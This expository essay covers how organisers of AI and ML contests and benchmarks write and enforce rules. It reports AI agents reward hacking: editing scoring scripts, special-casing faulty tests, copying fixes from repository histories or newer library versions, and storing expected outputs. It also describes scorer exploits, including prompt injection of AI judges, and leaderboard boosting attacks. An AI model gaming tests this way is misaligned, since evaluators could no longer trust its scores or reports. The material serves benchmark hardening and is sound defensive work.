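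### Clauses about the spirit of the rules

Contests often state their purpose by banning violations of the spirit of the rules. The *Rules* of the Edge LLMs Challenge, a contest to build compact language models, allow the organisers to disqualify a team that has broken no explicit rule if it violates "the spirit of the honour system" or exploits the community unfairly.

The clause gives the organisers wide power but gives entrants little idea how they will use it. The spirit of an honour system is presumably honesty, which doesn't settle whether a particular compression trick is welcome. The rules do mention fair evaluation and reproducible results as their aims, but they don't name a judge, set a standard of proof, or specify whether a team may answer an accusation.

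The precise rules beside it also have problems. One bright-line rule lets teams train only on two named datasets, C4 and Alpaca, but the same paragraph forbids any copyrighted data. C4 is text collected from the public web, much of it under copyright, so a team that trains on C4 probably breaks the copyright rule. Another rule disqualifies teams that submit "very similar results", although two honest teams using the same data and the same well-known method could easily do that.

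AlgoPerf, a benchmark and contest for methods of training neural networks faster, has a more useful version. According to its documentation, whether a doubtful entry is allowed depends on what information the code uses and what it does with that information. For example, code may check the size of a model's components to decide how much memory to use, but it may not use those sizes to identify the test model and load settings prepared for it. As a rule of thumb, a method is acceptable if one could reasonably expect it to work about as well on models outside the test, without further human effort.

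An engineer can apply those questions to her own code before she submits it, which she couldn't do with only an appeal to the spirit of the rules. They resemble SPEC's test of wide applicability and explain why the same information is harmless in one entry and cheating in another. On the front page of *AlgoPerf*, MLCommons invites anyone to propose rule changes or ask for clarifications in public. Every entrant can read the answers, whereas a reply to a private email would help only the team that sent it.

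### The data rule in Facebook's deepfake contest

Facebook's Deepfake Detection Challenge shows how much an unclear rule can cost. Competitors built programs to tell real videos from ones in which software had altered a face. The contest ran on Kaggle until spring 2020 and offered $1 million in prizes. A team called All Faces Are Real finished first on the final leaderboard, a position worth $500,000.

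The contest allowed outside data if it was available to everyone and its licence permitted commercial use. The team used publicly available data that met those conditions. But a separate rule required permission from anyone who appeared in the winners' documentation. Facebook applied this rule to the training data and asked for permission from the people shown in it. The team had no way to identify them, and it lost first place and the prize.

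The team explained in a public post that it hadn't understood "documentation" to include training data, which was a natural reading. Nothing suggests that the team hid anything or that its score was misleading. Its entry broke a rule without exploiting the contest, unlike GPT-4o's flood of random data, which was an exploit that broke no rule. Facebook may still have had good reason to refuse the entry, since using strangers' faces without consent is legally risky and hard to defend in public.

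A purpose clause about honest measurement wouldn't have helped, because Facebook's concern was consent. The team needed a sentence in the rule on outside data, where competitors would look for it, stating that a licence wasn't enough if the data showed identifiable people. A list of approved datasets would also have worked, as would a deadline, some weeks before the end, for Facebook to accept or reject each dataset that teams declared.

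Under a double reasonableness test, nobody could have blamed the team, because its reading was at least defensible. The team might still have lost the prize, since an organiser may have to reject an entry it can't lawfully use. But the organiser could fairly pay some compensation if its own wording caused the mistake.

### One rule written three ways

An organiser might want to test whether an agent can find and fix a bug in an open-source library without copying the existing fix. The agent would need the internet to install packages. o3 was in roughly this situation on SWE-bench Verified when it read a newer version of the library.

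A list might read: "The agent may use the internet only to install packages. It may not visit any other site."

A purpose clause might read: "This test measures whether the agent can find and fix the bug itself. The agent may not use the internet in any way that defeats this purpose."

A layered rule both states its purpose and lists forbidden acts: "This test measures whether the agent can find and fix the bug itself. The agent may install packages and read official documentation. It may not view a later version of this library, a published fix or any discussion of this bug, by any route, including the package installer. If it gets the fix in some other way, the score will not count, and the entrant will face a penalty only if nobody could reasonably have thought the act was allowed."

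| What the agent does | List | Purpose clause | Layered rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the programming language's official manual | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
| Reads a forum answer about a similar bug in another library | Forbidden | Unclear | Unclear, but a penalty is unlikely |
| Opens the web page with the published fix | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Installs the newer version of the library and copies the repaired code | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |

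The list forbids the agent from reading a manual that any programmer would use, yet it permits the worst act in the table because the agent used the package installer to do it. An organiser could add that act to the list after seeing it, but the first agent to try it would keep its score.

The purpose clause handles both of those cases well. It is harder to apply to the forum answer, which might contain a general hint or almost the whole solution. Two judges could disagree about whether using that answer is allowed, and the entrant can't predict which judge she will get. The clause is also harder for an agent to follow, because the agent has to work out for itself what would defeat the aim.

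The layered rule doesn't settle the forum case either, but it reduces what the entrant can lose, and the organiser can publish its decision and add the case to the list for the next edition. The rule takes four sentences to cover internet use alone, and a contest with ten such rules would start to become hard to follow. Layering is worth the trouble for the two or three rules that entrants have most reason to get around, while team size and time limits need only a number.

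None of the three versions covers an agent that remembers the fix from its training data. This may be the most common way to get the answer without solving the problem, and no rule about internet use can prevent it. To rule it out, the organiser would need to choose a bug that nobody had fixed before the model was trained.

### Searching a draft for gaps with a language model

Competitors can ask a language model how to get around the rules, and organisers can do the same first. The security researcher Bruce Schneier argued in 2021 that AI systems would learn to search tax codes for loopholes much as they search software for bugs, and that lawmakers could run the same search on a bill before passing it. In 2022 Andrew Blair-Stanek, Nils Holzenberger and Benjamin Van Durme proposed Shelter Check, a tool for doing this in tax law. Neither proposal measured how many real gaps a model would find.

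CAISI's experience offers some practical support. It had several AI models independently review the same transcripts and looked for cases where they disagreed. These often pointed to an unclear instruction, which CAISI then rewrote. The instructions were for the reviewers, not the agents under test, but the method should also work on instructions for agents.

An organiser could briefly describe thirty acts, including many that should be allowed, and ask models from different developers to judge each one under the draft rules. If the models disagree with each other, the wording is probably ambiguous. If they agree with each other but not with the organiser, the wording is clear but doesn't say what the organiser meant. CAISI's old ban on outside information had the second problem, because any careful reader would have concluded that it forbade downloading source code.

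This only tests acts that the organiser has thought of. To find others, the organiser can give a model the rules and the scorer's code and ask for entries that obey every rule and score well without the ability being tested. For the program that counts days between dates, a current model would very likely suggest hard-coding the twenty visible answers. It will also suggest many things that wouldn't work, so someone has to try the promising ones.

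A search that finds no loopholes in the draft is weak evidence that the rules are sound. Entrants may have months, a prize to win and a better model than the organiser used. They may also know facts that aren't in the draft. In the PetFinder contest, the adoption records of animals in the hidden test set were on a public website, but a model checking the rules wouldn't have had that information unless someone had included it.

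The method is better suited to contradictions between rules, because all the evidence is in the text. If several models had been given the full rules of the deepfake contest and asked whether a team could train on an openly licensed video of a stranger, they would probably have found the clause about permission or disagreed about whether it applied. Facebook could then have rewritten the clause before anyone started training.

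## Which rules can the test enforce by its own construction?

In the date example, the agent can edit the script that checks its answers. The organiser can tell it not to, or can score the program with a separate copy of the script that the agent never touches. The separate copy also works on agents that would ignore the instruction, so obedient agents aren't at a disadvantage, and nobody has to search transcripts for edits or decide what the agent meant by them. The International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence does much the same for human contestants by supplying their laptops.

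Instructions alone don't stop all cheating. Even under Dreadnode's severe warning, some agents searched the web for solutions. Removing network access prevents this. But building a rule into the test takes engineering work and computing time, and it can make the task less realistic or cause the scorer to reject honest solutions.

### Keeping the scorer out of reach

*RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) measured what agents do when they can edit the script that scores them. The agents had to improve three machine-learning programs, which assessed credit risk, classified images and judged whether sentences were positive or negative. Each agent's workspace held the training code, the data and the scoring script, and the agent could change any file. It could therefore raise its score dishonestly by altering the script or training on the test data.

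The experiment compared four levels of protection. Scripted attacks, 120 for each level and model, gave the same result every time:

| Protection | Altering the scorer | Training on test data |
|---|---|---|
| None | Works | Works |
| Scorer locked | Fails | Works |
| Test data blocked during training | Works | Fails |
| Both | Fails | Fails |

An agent edited the scoring script in its workspace even though the scorer was locked. The edit had no effect because the final score came from an untouched copy elsewhere.

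Atinafu and Cohen then told agents to improve the score, without suggesting any attack. The agents tried to alter the scorer in about half of the runs and never tried to read the test data during training. Locking the scorer cut successful tampering to zero. It also raised the median running time by 25–31%, compared with about 2% for a control agent that changed nothing, because working agents evaluate their programs more often and each evaluation involves extra checks.

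The 50% figure is weak evidence about current agents. The models were TinyLlama and Qwen1.5-7B, which are small and old, and any edit to the scoring script counted as an attempt, even a clumsy one. The figure also combines two agent set-ups that ran equally often, so one could have edited the script every time and the other never.

Recent models may cheat in ways that locking the scorer doesn't prevent. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) gave three Claude 5.5 models programming tasks with faulty tests that no correct program could pass, and left the test files editable. The models passed 55 times, always by writing a special case for the faulty test into their own program. None of the 55 entries altered a test or interfered with the scorer. In 16 of them, the model included the special case in its first version, before running any tests, so it only needed to read them.

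Restoring the test files before scoring, as SWE-bench Verified does, is an easier form of protection. But in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that the scorer restored the official test files but kept any new files the agent had added, and some kinds of added file could change how the tests ran or what they reported. It is safer to start scoring from a clean copy of the whole project and bring over only the files the task asks the agent to change.

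### Hiding tests and removing answers

An agent can't write special cases for tests it hasn't seen. In the *ImpossibleBench* experiments, Zhong and colleagues hid the tests for the longer SWE-bench tasks, and successful cheating fell to almost nothing. Performance on the ordinary versions of the tasks also fell, probably because the tests had told honest agents what the program was supposed to do. Letting agents read the tests but not edit them restored that performance. It reduced cheating most for Claude Opus 4.1, which mainly cheated by editing tests, but agents could still write special cases.

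The usual compromise is to show some tests and hide others, as *EvilGenie* does, but every hidden test has to follow from the task description. A mistake like those in *EvilGenie*'s faulty problems is worse in a hidden test, because an honest agent fails without any chance to notice or report the contradiction.

The agent's environment may also contain the answers. Software projects keep a history of every change, so if the organiser copies the whole history into a bug-fixing test, the test can include the fix. Wang and colleagues report that IQuest-Coder-V1, a model with a claimed score of 81.4% on SWE-bench, copied about a quarter of its correct answers from such histories. CAISI recommends deleting the histories and any other files that reveal solutions.

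Deleting files doesn't help if the answers are public. NetArena, a benchmark for managing computer networks, published 5,000 questions with their answers in its online code repository. An organiser in that position needs new questions, as Kaggle did in the PetFinder contest.

*VibeTraining-Bench* (2026), in which agents try to improve other AI systems, combines several of these measures. The agent and the scorer run in separate containers (sealed-off software environments), and the agent has no access to outside networks. The agent can request scores on validation tasks while it works, but it never sees the test tasks. The scorer runs the agent's chosen version on the test tasks once, at the end, so the agent can't use its test score to make further changes.

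### Closing the internet

CAISI now runs its coding tests without internet access. In its cybersecurity tests, agents can install software packages and visit a list of approved sites. It chose this policy after checking how agents had used the internet in earlier tests. They had mostly installed packages, but in cybersecurity tests they had also read documentation and looked up the factors of large numbers in a public database, which human competitors do too.

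Even a connection meant only for installing packages can leak the fix for a bug, as it did with o3. An organiser can install the necessary packages in advance or offer only package versions released before the fix. This takes some work for each task but is much more reliable than asking the agent not to look at newer versions.

The main drawback of a closed network is that it makes the test less realistic. A programmer at work can look things up, and so can a criminal planning a cyberattack. An offline test may show fairly well whether a model can fix a bug unaided, yet understate what somebody could do with the same model and an ordinary internet connection. This matters most in safety testing, where CAISI wants to know the upper limit of a model's ability under realistic conditions. Testing both with and without the internet would help, although people would still have to check the online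 runs for copied answers.

Organisers also need to publish the setting they used. CAISI ran SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators ran it without, and it learned of the difference only by reading their transcripts. It now asks benchmark designers to specify the internet access an agent should have.

### How MineRL enforced a ban on hand-coding

A locked scorer doesn't stop an entrant from putting the answers into her own harness. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, accept that no repair to a scorer can prevent this if the developer controls how the agent runs. The organiser can take back that control by running the entry, but hidden answers such as OpenBlock's would still work in an identical rerun, so the organiser also has to change something those answers depend on.

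MineRL, a series of contests set in the video game Minecraft, did this to enforce an unusually difficult rule, a ban on hand-coded knowledge of the game. The organisers wanted learning methods that would work outside Minecraft. Entrants built agents that tried to obtain a diamond, which requires a long sequence of steps from cutting wood to making an iron pickaxe. An entrant could reward her agent for reaching unfamiliar situations, for example, but not for approaching things that looked like trees.

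In the first round of the 2019 MineRL competition, teams trained their own agents, and a committee read the code of the leading entries. *Retrospective Analysis of the 2019 MineRL Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2020) reports that checking for hand-coded behaviour, which the rules banned, took more hours than expected. No other rule caused this kind of trouble. The limits on training time and the amount of play were easy to enforce because they were numerical.

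Thirteen teams qualified for the second round, in which they could submit the code that trained their agents. The organisers ran it from scratch for six days, with no network connection, in a version of Minecraft with new textures and altered actions. An agent that relied on the exact colour of a tree trunk would probably have failed. The organisers also deleted every file larger than 4 megabytes to stop teams from bringing in a model they had already trained.

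These measures still left room for hand-coding. Teams worked hard to simplify the agent's controls using what they knew about the game, and all the top nine reduced the set of actions in some way. The organisers therefore removed the meaning from the controls in 2020.

An agent in the 2020 contest chose 64 numbers between −1 and 1 instead of a named action such as "craft a table". A program called a decoder turned the numbers into an action in the game. *Towards robust and domain agnostic reinforcement learning competitions* (Guss, Milani and colleagues, 2021) explains how the organisers trained the decoder together with an encoder, which turned actions into numbers. They trained the pair so that encoding an action and then decoding it gave back almost exactly the same action. The training also pushed the decoder to produce a valid action from any 64 numbers in the range. The agent could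 therefore still do everything in the game, but an entrant couldn't write "if you have enough wood, craft a table", because she didn't know which numbers meant wood or crafting.

AIcrowd's rules for the 2021 contest forbade teams from working out the code by experiment. Under the rules, the organisers would also change the code for the second round and retrain each entry on private data, so anything a team had worked out and written into its program would be useless.

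Guss and colleagues report that the scrambling "completely prevented" teams from hand-designing actions. Many teams instead grouped human players' recorded actions into clusters, often more than a hundred, and had the agent choose among them. This requires no knowledge of Minecraft and could work in other games, as the organisers wanted.

The average score of the top nine finalists fell from 25.84 in 2019 to 16.42 in 2020. Scores should fall somewhat when competitors lose a shortcut, but other things had changed too, and the organisers partly blamed the pandemic for a drop in submissions. Entrants still knew that the game was Minecraft, and several divided the task into stages to suit it. The pictures the agent saw weren't scrambled.

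Retraining was so expensive that the organisers could offer it only to finalists. In 2019 it also delayed the results, because each entry had to train for a fixed number of days on a particular type of machine. Part of the ban still depended on honesty. The 2021 rules let teams download publicly available models that had not been trained on Minecraft data, with the instruction "Don't abuse this."

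### BenchJack's audit of ten benchmarks

Wang and colleagues found the gap in SWE-bench's restored files with BenchJack, an AI tool for auditing benchmarks that they released in May 2026. They first sorted the flaws behind known cases of reward hacking into eight classes, which they also turned into a checklist of 30 questions for benchmark designers. The remedies below come from that checklist.

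| Flaw | What is wrong | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation failure | The agent and the scorer share an environment | Score the entry outside the agent's environment |
| Answers shipped with the test | The agent can reach the reference solution | Keep answers out of the agent's files |
| Remote code execution | The scorer runs text from the agent as a program | Treat the agent's output only as data |
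| Prompt injection of an AI judge | The judge can mistake the agent's answer for instructions | Mark off the answer and check the verdict against fixed rules |
| Weak string matching | The scorer accepts any text that contains the right answer | Require exact or nearly exact short answers |
| Gaps in scoring logic | The scorer checks something easier than the task | Submit empty answers and investigate any that score points |
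| Trust in untrusted output | The scorer believes a result the agent could have written | Check the scoring files and protect them from changes |
| Excessive permissions | The agent has powers the task doesn't need | Grant only the necessary access |

BenchJack uses a coding agent (Claude Code in these experiments) to audit a benchmark in three stages. It first reads the code to find how the test runs, where the scoring happens and where the tested agent's output reaches the scorer. It then looks for each class of flaw, with the help of ordinary programs that search for risky code, and records each flaw's location, severity and affected tasks.

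In the last stage, BenchJack tries to build a working exploit that gets the highest possible score without doing the tasks. The exploit must go through the benchmark's official procedure and use only information and actions available to a model during a normal test. A working exploit makes the findings easier to trust because a person can check its score more easily than a long list of suspected flaws.

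BenchJack reported 219 flaws in ten popular benchmarks and built a working exploit for each benchmark. On nine of them, including SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, the exploit got a nearly perfect score without solving any tasks. The exception was AgentBench, whose tasks vary more, but the exploit still worked on every task in one group.

The number of flaws in a benchmark is a poor guide to how vulnerable it is. Most of the flaws affected either a single task or the entire benchmark. Isolation failures were relatively few, but one could expose every task, while dozens of small scoring errors might barely change the total score. An organiser with limited time should therefore first check how well the agent is isolated from the scorer.

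A near-perfect exploit shows that cheating is possible, but it doesn't mean that published scores came from cheating. The share of tasks found to be vulnerable also depends on how the audit is done. Zhong, Segal and colleagues asked three models to cheat on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0 without showing them the scorer's code, and counted 13 vulnerable tasks. BenchJack, which could read the scorer's code, found an exploit for nearly all of the 89 tasks in the version it audited.

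Wang and colleagues next had a coding agent repair the benchmarks. One round of repairs stopped almost all of the original exploits. But when BenchJack audited the repaired versions, the share of exploitable tasks had fallen by more than half on only four benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench were still highly exploitable because their designs let the agent and the scorer share too much. A small patch could close one route, but it couldn't separate the agent from the scorer, so other routes remained.

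The other four benchmarks, AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro, had sounder designs. Three rounds of auditing and repair cut the share of exploitable tasks from nearly 100% to under 10% on each, and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld. Zero means only that BenchJack found no further exploits, and a stronger model might still find some.

### Repairing scorers without rejecting honest work

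The hacker-fixer loop, which Zhong, Segal and colleagues published in June 2026, uses three AI agents to make a scorer harder to exploit. The "hacker" tries to pass the test without doing the task, and the "fixer" changes the scorer to block whatever worked. A "solver" then attempts the task honestly. The change stays only if the solver passes, so the fixer can't block exploits by making the scorer reject everything. The loop repeats until the hacker fails or the budget runs out.

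The hacker can read the scorer's code, which an agent in a normal test usually can't. This access is meant to help a weak model find flaws that a stronger one might find without it. Fixers working on different tasks can also share repairs, which saves a lot of work when the tasks use the same scoring code.

Gemini 3 Flash did the repairs, and the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro then attacked the results. Some attacks followed exploits that other people had published, and in others the model had to find its own. The success rates on two benchmarks were:

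| Test of the scorer | KernelBench before | KernelBench after | Terminal-Bench before | Terminal-Bench after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks using published exploits | 62% | 0% | 50% | 39% |
| Attacks without hints | 76% | 0% | 39% | 17% |
| Honest attempts accepted | 98% | 98% | 76% | 65% |

The KernelBench result is less general than it looks, because all of its tasks in this experiment used the same scoring code. The attacks tested one scorer, whereas the Terminal-Bench figures cover 77 tasks. The repaired scorer accepted 98% of honest attempts only after the team had the fixer relax two of its defences. To save time, the team had replaced the solver with a fixed reference solution that didn't use the standard method for submitting this kind of program. As a result, nobody noticed when the fixer blocked that method, and the final scorer at first rejected every honest attempt.

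Terminal-Bench had a real solver throughout, but its repaired scorers still rejected more honest work. One task was to correct a faulty statistical program. The fixer added a check that compared part of the calculation with a reference version. This caught agents that faked a successful result, but it also rejected honest programs that used a slightly different formula.

Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) improved the method in October in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*. Their version first isolates the scorer by passing only a listed set of the agent's output files to a fresh environment for scoring. The loop then repairs both the scorer and the list. The list matters because the agent can tamper with any file on it. In one bug-fixing task, the list at first included the whole project folder, so the agent's test files could replace the real ones.

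GPT-5.6-Luna, a weaker model, made the repairs for 102 Terminal-Bench tasks. Claude Opus 5 then attempted the tasks honestly and, when instructed, attacked them. The attack rates below therefore don't show how often it would cheat without being told to.

| Opus 5's success rate | Original | Scorer isolated | Isolated and repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest attempts | 93.1% | 94.4% | 91.2% |
| Attacks without hints | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
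| Attacks using published exploits | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
| Attacks with the scorer's code | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |

Isolation provided most of the protection against published exploits and did not reduce honest performance. It barely helped against an attacker who could read the scorer's code, and that attacker still succeeded more than half the time after up to 15 rounds of repairs. An organiser therefore has good reason to keep the scorer secret during a contest. But outsiders can't find mistakes in hidden code, so a private scorer needs more checking before the contest starts.

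Honest performance held up better than in June because each repair had to pass three checks. An AI reviewer looked for changes to the task, the scorer had to accept a collection of known honest solutions, and a solver had to complete the task from scratch. Without these checks, Opus 5's honest success rate fell to 71.2%. For one task, a proposed repair accepted all 11 known solutions but left a file that a new solution needed off the list. The solver's attempt therefore failed, and the fixer put the file back.

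Some rules can't be enforced by fixing the scorer alone. One Terminal-Bench task asks the agent to destroy a file by overwriting it several times before deleting it. The scorer runs in a container without access to the underlying disk, so the result is the same whether the agent overwrote the file first or just deleted it. The organiser has to give the scorer a way to examine the disk or drop the task.

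## How many attempts and how much feedback should competitors get?

A competitor can learn the answers to a hidden test without seeing them, because each score gives her a little information about which of her answers are right. Suppose a test has 10,000 yes-or-no questions and the organiser returns exact scores. She submits any list of answers, then changes the first one and submits again. Her score rises by a hundredth of a percentage point if the new answer is right and falls by the same amount if it is wrong. By repeating this for each question, she can get a perfect score after about 10,000 submissions, even if she knows nothing about the subject.

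Few organisers would let one entrant submit that often, but the *boosting attack* in *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) gains a real advantage from far fewer attempts.

### The boosting attack

The entrant starts by submitting lists of random answers. A list gets 5,000 questions right on average, with a standard deviation of √10,000 / 2 = 50. The average distance from 5,000 is 50 × √(2/π), or about 40. She keeps each list that scores above half and flips every answer in each list that scores below half, so that 4,960 right answers become 5,040. (Blum and Hardt discard the low-scoring lists instead, which wastes about half of the submissions.) Her lists are now right on 50.4% of the questions on average. For each question, her final entry gives the most common answer among these lists.

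One list at 50.4% is nearly worthless, but the vote adds up many small advantages. With *k* lists, the number of right votes on a question averages 0.00399*k* above half, and its standard deviation is √*k* / 2. Dividing the first by the second puts the average 0.00798√*k* standard deviations above half. The normal distribution then gives the chance that the right answer wins the vote:

| Submissions | Standard deviations above half | Expected accuracy |
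|---|---|---|
| 52 | 0.058 | 52.3% |
| 400 | 0.160 | 56.3% |
| 5,000 | 0.564 | 71.4% |

When the gain is small, it is close to √(*k*/*n*) / π, where *n* is the number of questions. Ten submissions therefore add about one percentage point on this test. To allow 100 submissions at the same risk, an organiser needs 100,000 questions.

None of this gain carries over to new questions. In Blum and Hardt's trial of the attack, the public leaderboard scored entries against 4,000 answers and greatly overstated the final entry's accuracy. The entry was right about half the time on 8,000 other questions.

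Rounding the scores helps less than one might expect. If the organiser reports only whole percentages, about two thirds of the random lists will show 50%, and the entrant can discard them. The remaining lists have scores further from 50% than the average list, so a vote among them alone reaches about 73% after 5,000 submissions, slightly better than the simple attack does with exact scores.

### Reporting only clear improvements

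Under Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, the leaderboard shows a new score only when an entry beats the entrant's previous best by more than a step the organiser chooses, such as one percentage point. The new score is rounded to the nearest multiple of the step. Otherwise the leaderboard repeats the old score, and the entrant can't tell whether the new entry was slightly better or much worse.

This removes nearly all the information the boosting attack relies on. The hundredth random list has a one in a hundred chance of beating the previous 99, and summing these chances over 5,000 lists gives only about nine new bests, even before the organiser requires a margin. The entrant doesn't know which of the other lists to flip. In Blum and Hardt's trial, the Ladder overstated the final entry's accuracy by no more than one would expect from the luckiest random list.

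The Ladder also has a guarantee that holds whatever the entrant tries. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so with a step of 0.05 the displayed score can improve only about 20 times. This limits how many sequences of feedback she could receive, and therefore how closely she can fit an entry to the test. With a well-chosen step, the gap between the displayed best score and the true accuracy of her best entry is at most of the order of (log(*kn*)/*n*)^(1/3). On an ordinary leaderboard the gap can grow in proportion to √(*k*/*n*). Extra submissions raise the Ladder's limit much more slowly because *k* appears only inside a logarithm.

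The guarantee is weak for a test of this size, though. With 10,000 questions, 5,000 submissions and a step of five points, Blum and Hardt's theorem gives 95% confidence that the error is below about 17 points. That is a modest improvement on the 21 points that the boosting attack gains on an ordinary leaderboard. A million submissions raise the Ladder's limit only to about 19 points, whereas an attacker could have learned every answer from an ordinary leaderboard long before then. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) estimates that guaranteeing an error of one point takes a million test samples, which most contests don't have.

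Later researchers found attacks that work better against the Ladder. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) describes an attacker who keeps each change that makes the displayed score jump. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017) reports that a majority-vote attack is very effective against the standard Ladder, but that adding a little random noise to the scores mostly neutralizes it. Noise doesn't stop an entrant who opens a new account for every submission. Such an entrant always gets a score, because a first submission has no previous best to beat.

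The Ladder seems to do little harm to honest competitors. When Blum and Hardt applied it to 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle contest, the top ten barely changed. It still needs a rule limiting each entrant to one account.

### Baidu's extra submissions to ImageNet

ImageNet, a contest in which programs identify objects in photographs, allowed each team two submissions a week to its test server. A team from the Chinese company Baidu broke this limit. ImageNet (2015) found that the team had used at least 30 accounts to submit at least 200 times between 28 November 2014 and 13 May 2015, including more than 40 times in five days in March. The limit allowed about 48 submissions over the full period.

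Baidu had claimed a record error rate of 4.58%, against 4.8% for Google and 4.94% for Microsoft, according to The Register (2015). With differences this small, extra attempts can help even without a voting scheme. Suppose 200 versions of a program all have a true error rate of 5%, and the test has 100,000 images. The measured rates would vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 0.07 points. If the results were independent, the best of the 200 would look about 0.19 points better than its true rate, which is nearly Baidu's 0.22-point lead over Google. The real gain would be smaller because versions of one program mostly fail on the same images. ImageNet's organisers described the possible advantage as "small but potentially significant", and said a team could also use the test results to choose which methods to develop next.

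The organisers ruled that Baidu's results weren't directly comparable with other teams'. Because later entries might build on those results, the organisers also asked the team not to use the test server or enter the contest for 12 months. Baidu apologised. According to AIwire (2015), its internal inquiry found that a team leader had directed junior engineers to exceed the limit. The company dismissed Ren Wu, the scientist who had signed the apology.

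The team's defence relied on the wording of the rule, which ImageNet (2015) quotes as "you cannot make more than 2 submissions per week". "You" can mean a person or a team. In *A Look into Machine Learning's First Cheating Scandal*, dswalter quotes the team's argument that its paper had five authors, who could together make about 260 submissions in half a year. dswalter objects that no other team read the rule this way, and that such a rule would reward large teams. The number of accounts is also hard to explain, since five authors would need only five. Even so, the organisers could have avoided the argument by writing "Each team may make two submissions a week, from one account, however many members it has."

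### How much overfitting happens in ordinary contests

Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019) found little sign that leaderboards are usually unreliable, despite Baidu's case. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, they looked for overfitting in Kaggle contests, meaning entries fitted to chance features of one test set through repeated use. Kaggle contests suit this because competitors see their scores on a public part of the test, while a private part decides the winner. If competitors had fitted their entries to the public part, their private scores should be worse than their public ones.

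The team examined 120 contests with at least 1,000 submissions each. In the 34 scored by simple accuracy, public and private scores generally agreed closely. Across all submissions, the one exception was a contest whose organisers hadn't split the test data at random. Among the top tenth of submissions, two more contests had substantial gaps, one with only 90 public test examples and the other with data from just seven people. Elsewhere the gap was typically below one percentage point, though that can still decide a prize.

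Large tests probably account for much of this. Three of the four most popular accuracy contests had more than 50,000 public examples. On a test of 250,000 yes-or-no questions, 400 random submissions would gain only 1.3 points, compared with six points on a test of 10,000. Blum and Hardt suggest another reason. If competitors look only at whether their latest entry clearly beats their previous best, they in effect apply the Ladder to themselves.

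Results for automated tuning are more mixed. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) examines programs that try many settings for a model and keep the one that does best on a validation set. In about 60% of runs, this did not hurt performance on new data.

### Agents that keep trying

Roelofs and colleagues studied contests held before agents could revise a program for hours. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, a 2026 workshop paper from the machine-learning conference ICLR, tested three models that improved programs over 100 steps. At each step, the agent changed the code, received a visible score and chose which version to develop further. The researchers also scored each program on a hidden evaluation.

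On ALE-Bench, which consists of problems such as scheduling and packing, 46.8% of the optimizations improved the visible score without improving the hidden one. On KernelBench, the figure was 73.8%, and the gap between the share of tasks that improved on the visible test and the share that improved on the hidden test grew from 26.4 percentage points at step 10 to 57.8 at step 100.

These figures, which look much worse than Kaggle's, measure something different. Roelofs and colleagues measured how far accuracy fell, while the workshop paper counted how often an improvement failed to carry over, regardless of size. The KernelBench comparison also changed the task. The visible test timed one graphics-processor kernel on its own, and the hidden one timed the training of a whole neural network that used it. Because the kernel is only a small part of the network, an honest improvement to it may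 not speed up the training. ALE-Bench is a closer parallel to Kaggle because its hidden evaluation used a larger set of cases for the same problem, but the experiment covered only ten problems. Also, 100 steps are far fewer than the thousands an agent could take in a long contest.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), the fuller study that grew out of the workshop paper, found that more steps didn't reliably close the gap and in some settings widened it. In one run, an agent wrote a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Another version stored the expected outputs for the visible tests, and passed 97% of those and none of the hidden ones. The search program chose the second version because it compared only visible scores. This agent could read the visible tests, so the case isn't an example of learning answers from scores alone. But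 a search that keeps the highest score will choose a dishonest entry over an honest one that scores lower, however the agent got the higher score.

However, there is some evidence that long optimization doesn't have to make agents more inclined to cheat. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes a line of agents that repeatedly rewrote their own harness, with versions selected by a numerical grade. Reward hacking fell over successive versions when the researchers tested them on 38 combinations of kernel and training context not used in the selection. The result doesn't establish that the grade stayed accurate, because the researchers measured the decline on other tasks.

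Kaggle's record is therefore a weak reason to give agents unlimited scores on the test that decides a contest. Organisers can instead give practice scores on separate tasks and run the chosen entry on the deciding test once, as *VibeTraining-Bench* does.

### Reporting the best of 27 attempts

An entrant can also benefit from many attempts by publishing only the best one. On Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, people compare answers from two anonymous models, and their votes determine each model's rating. The Arena let companies test variants privately and publish a rating only for the model they released. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had tested 27 private variants before it released Llama 4.

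If all 27 variants were equally good, their ratings would differ only by luck, and the highest would be on average 2.0 standard deviations above the mean, assuming a normal distribution. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model, which received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, each with a margin of error of about 21 points. If those are 95% margins, the standard deviation due to luck is 21 / 1.96, or about 11 points, so choosing the best of 27 equal variants adds about 22 points. That could be worth several places, since four other models ranked between the two identical copies, which were only 17 points apart.

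LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* argues that the two copies' margins overlap, so the difference between them is noise. This is true, but a company that can choose among noisy ratings benefits from the noise. LMArena has a stronger argument against the paper's simulation, because its results depend on a spread between variants that the researchers chose arbitrarily. Singh and colleagues also describe the simulated gain inconsistently, as about 100 points for ten variants in one passage and about 50 points for 20 variants in another.

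LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which shrinks to nothing as new votes arrive. The gain could still have been 22 points earlier, because ratings vary less when they rest on more votes. If the chosen model collects as many new votes as it had during testing, and the Arena pools them all, a lucky gain of 22 points falls to 11. LMArena also argues that private testing helps companies find their best model. When the variants differ in quality, part of the winner's lead does reflect that difference.

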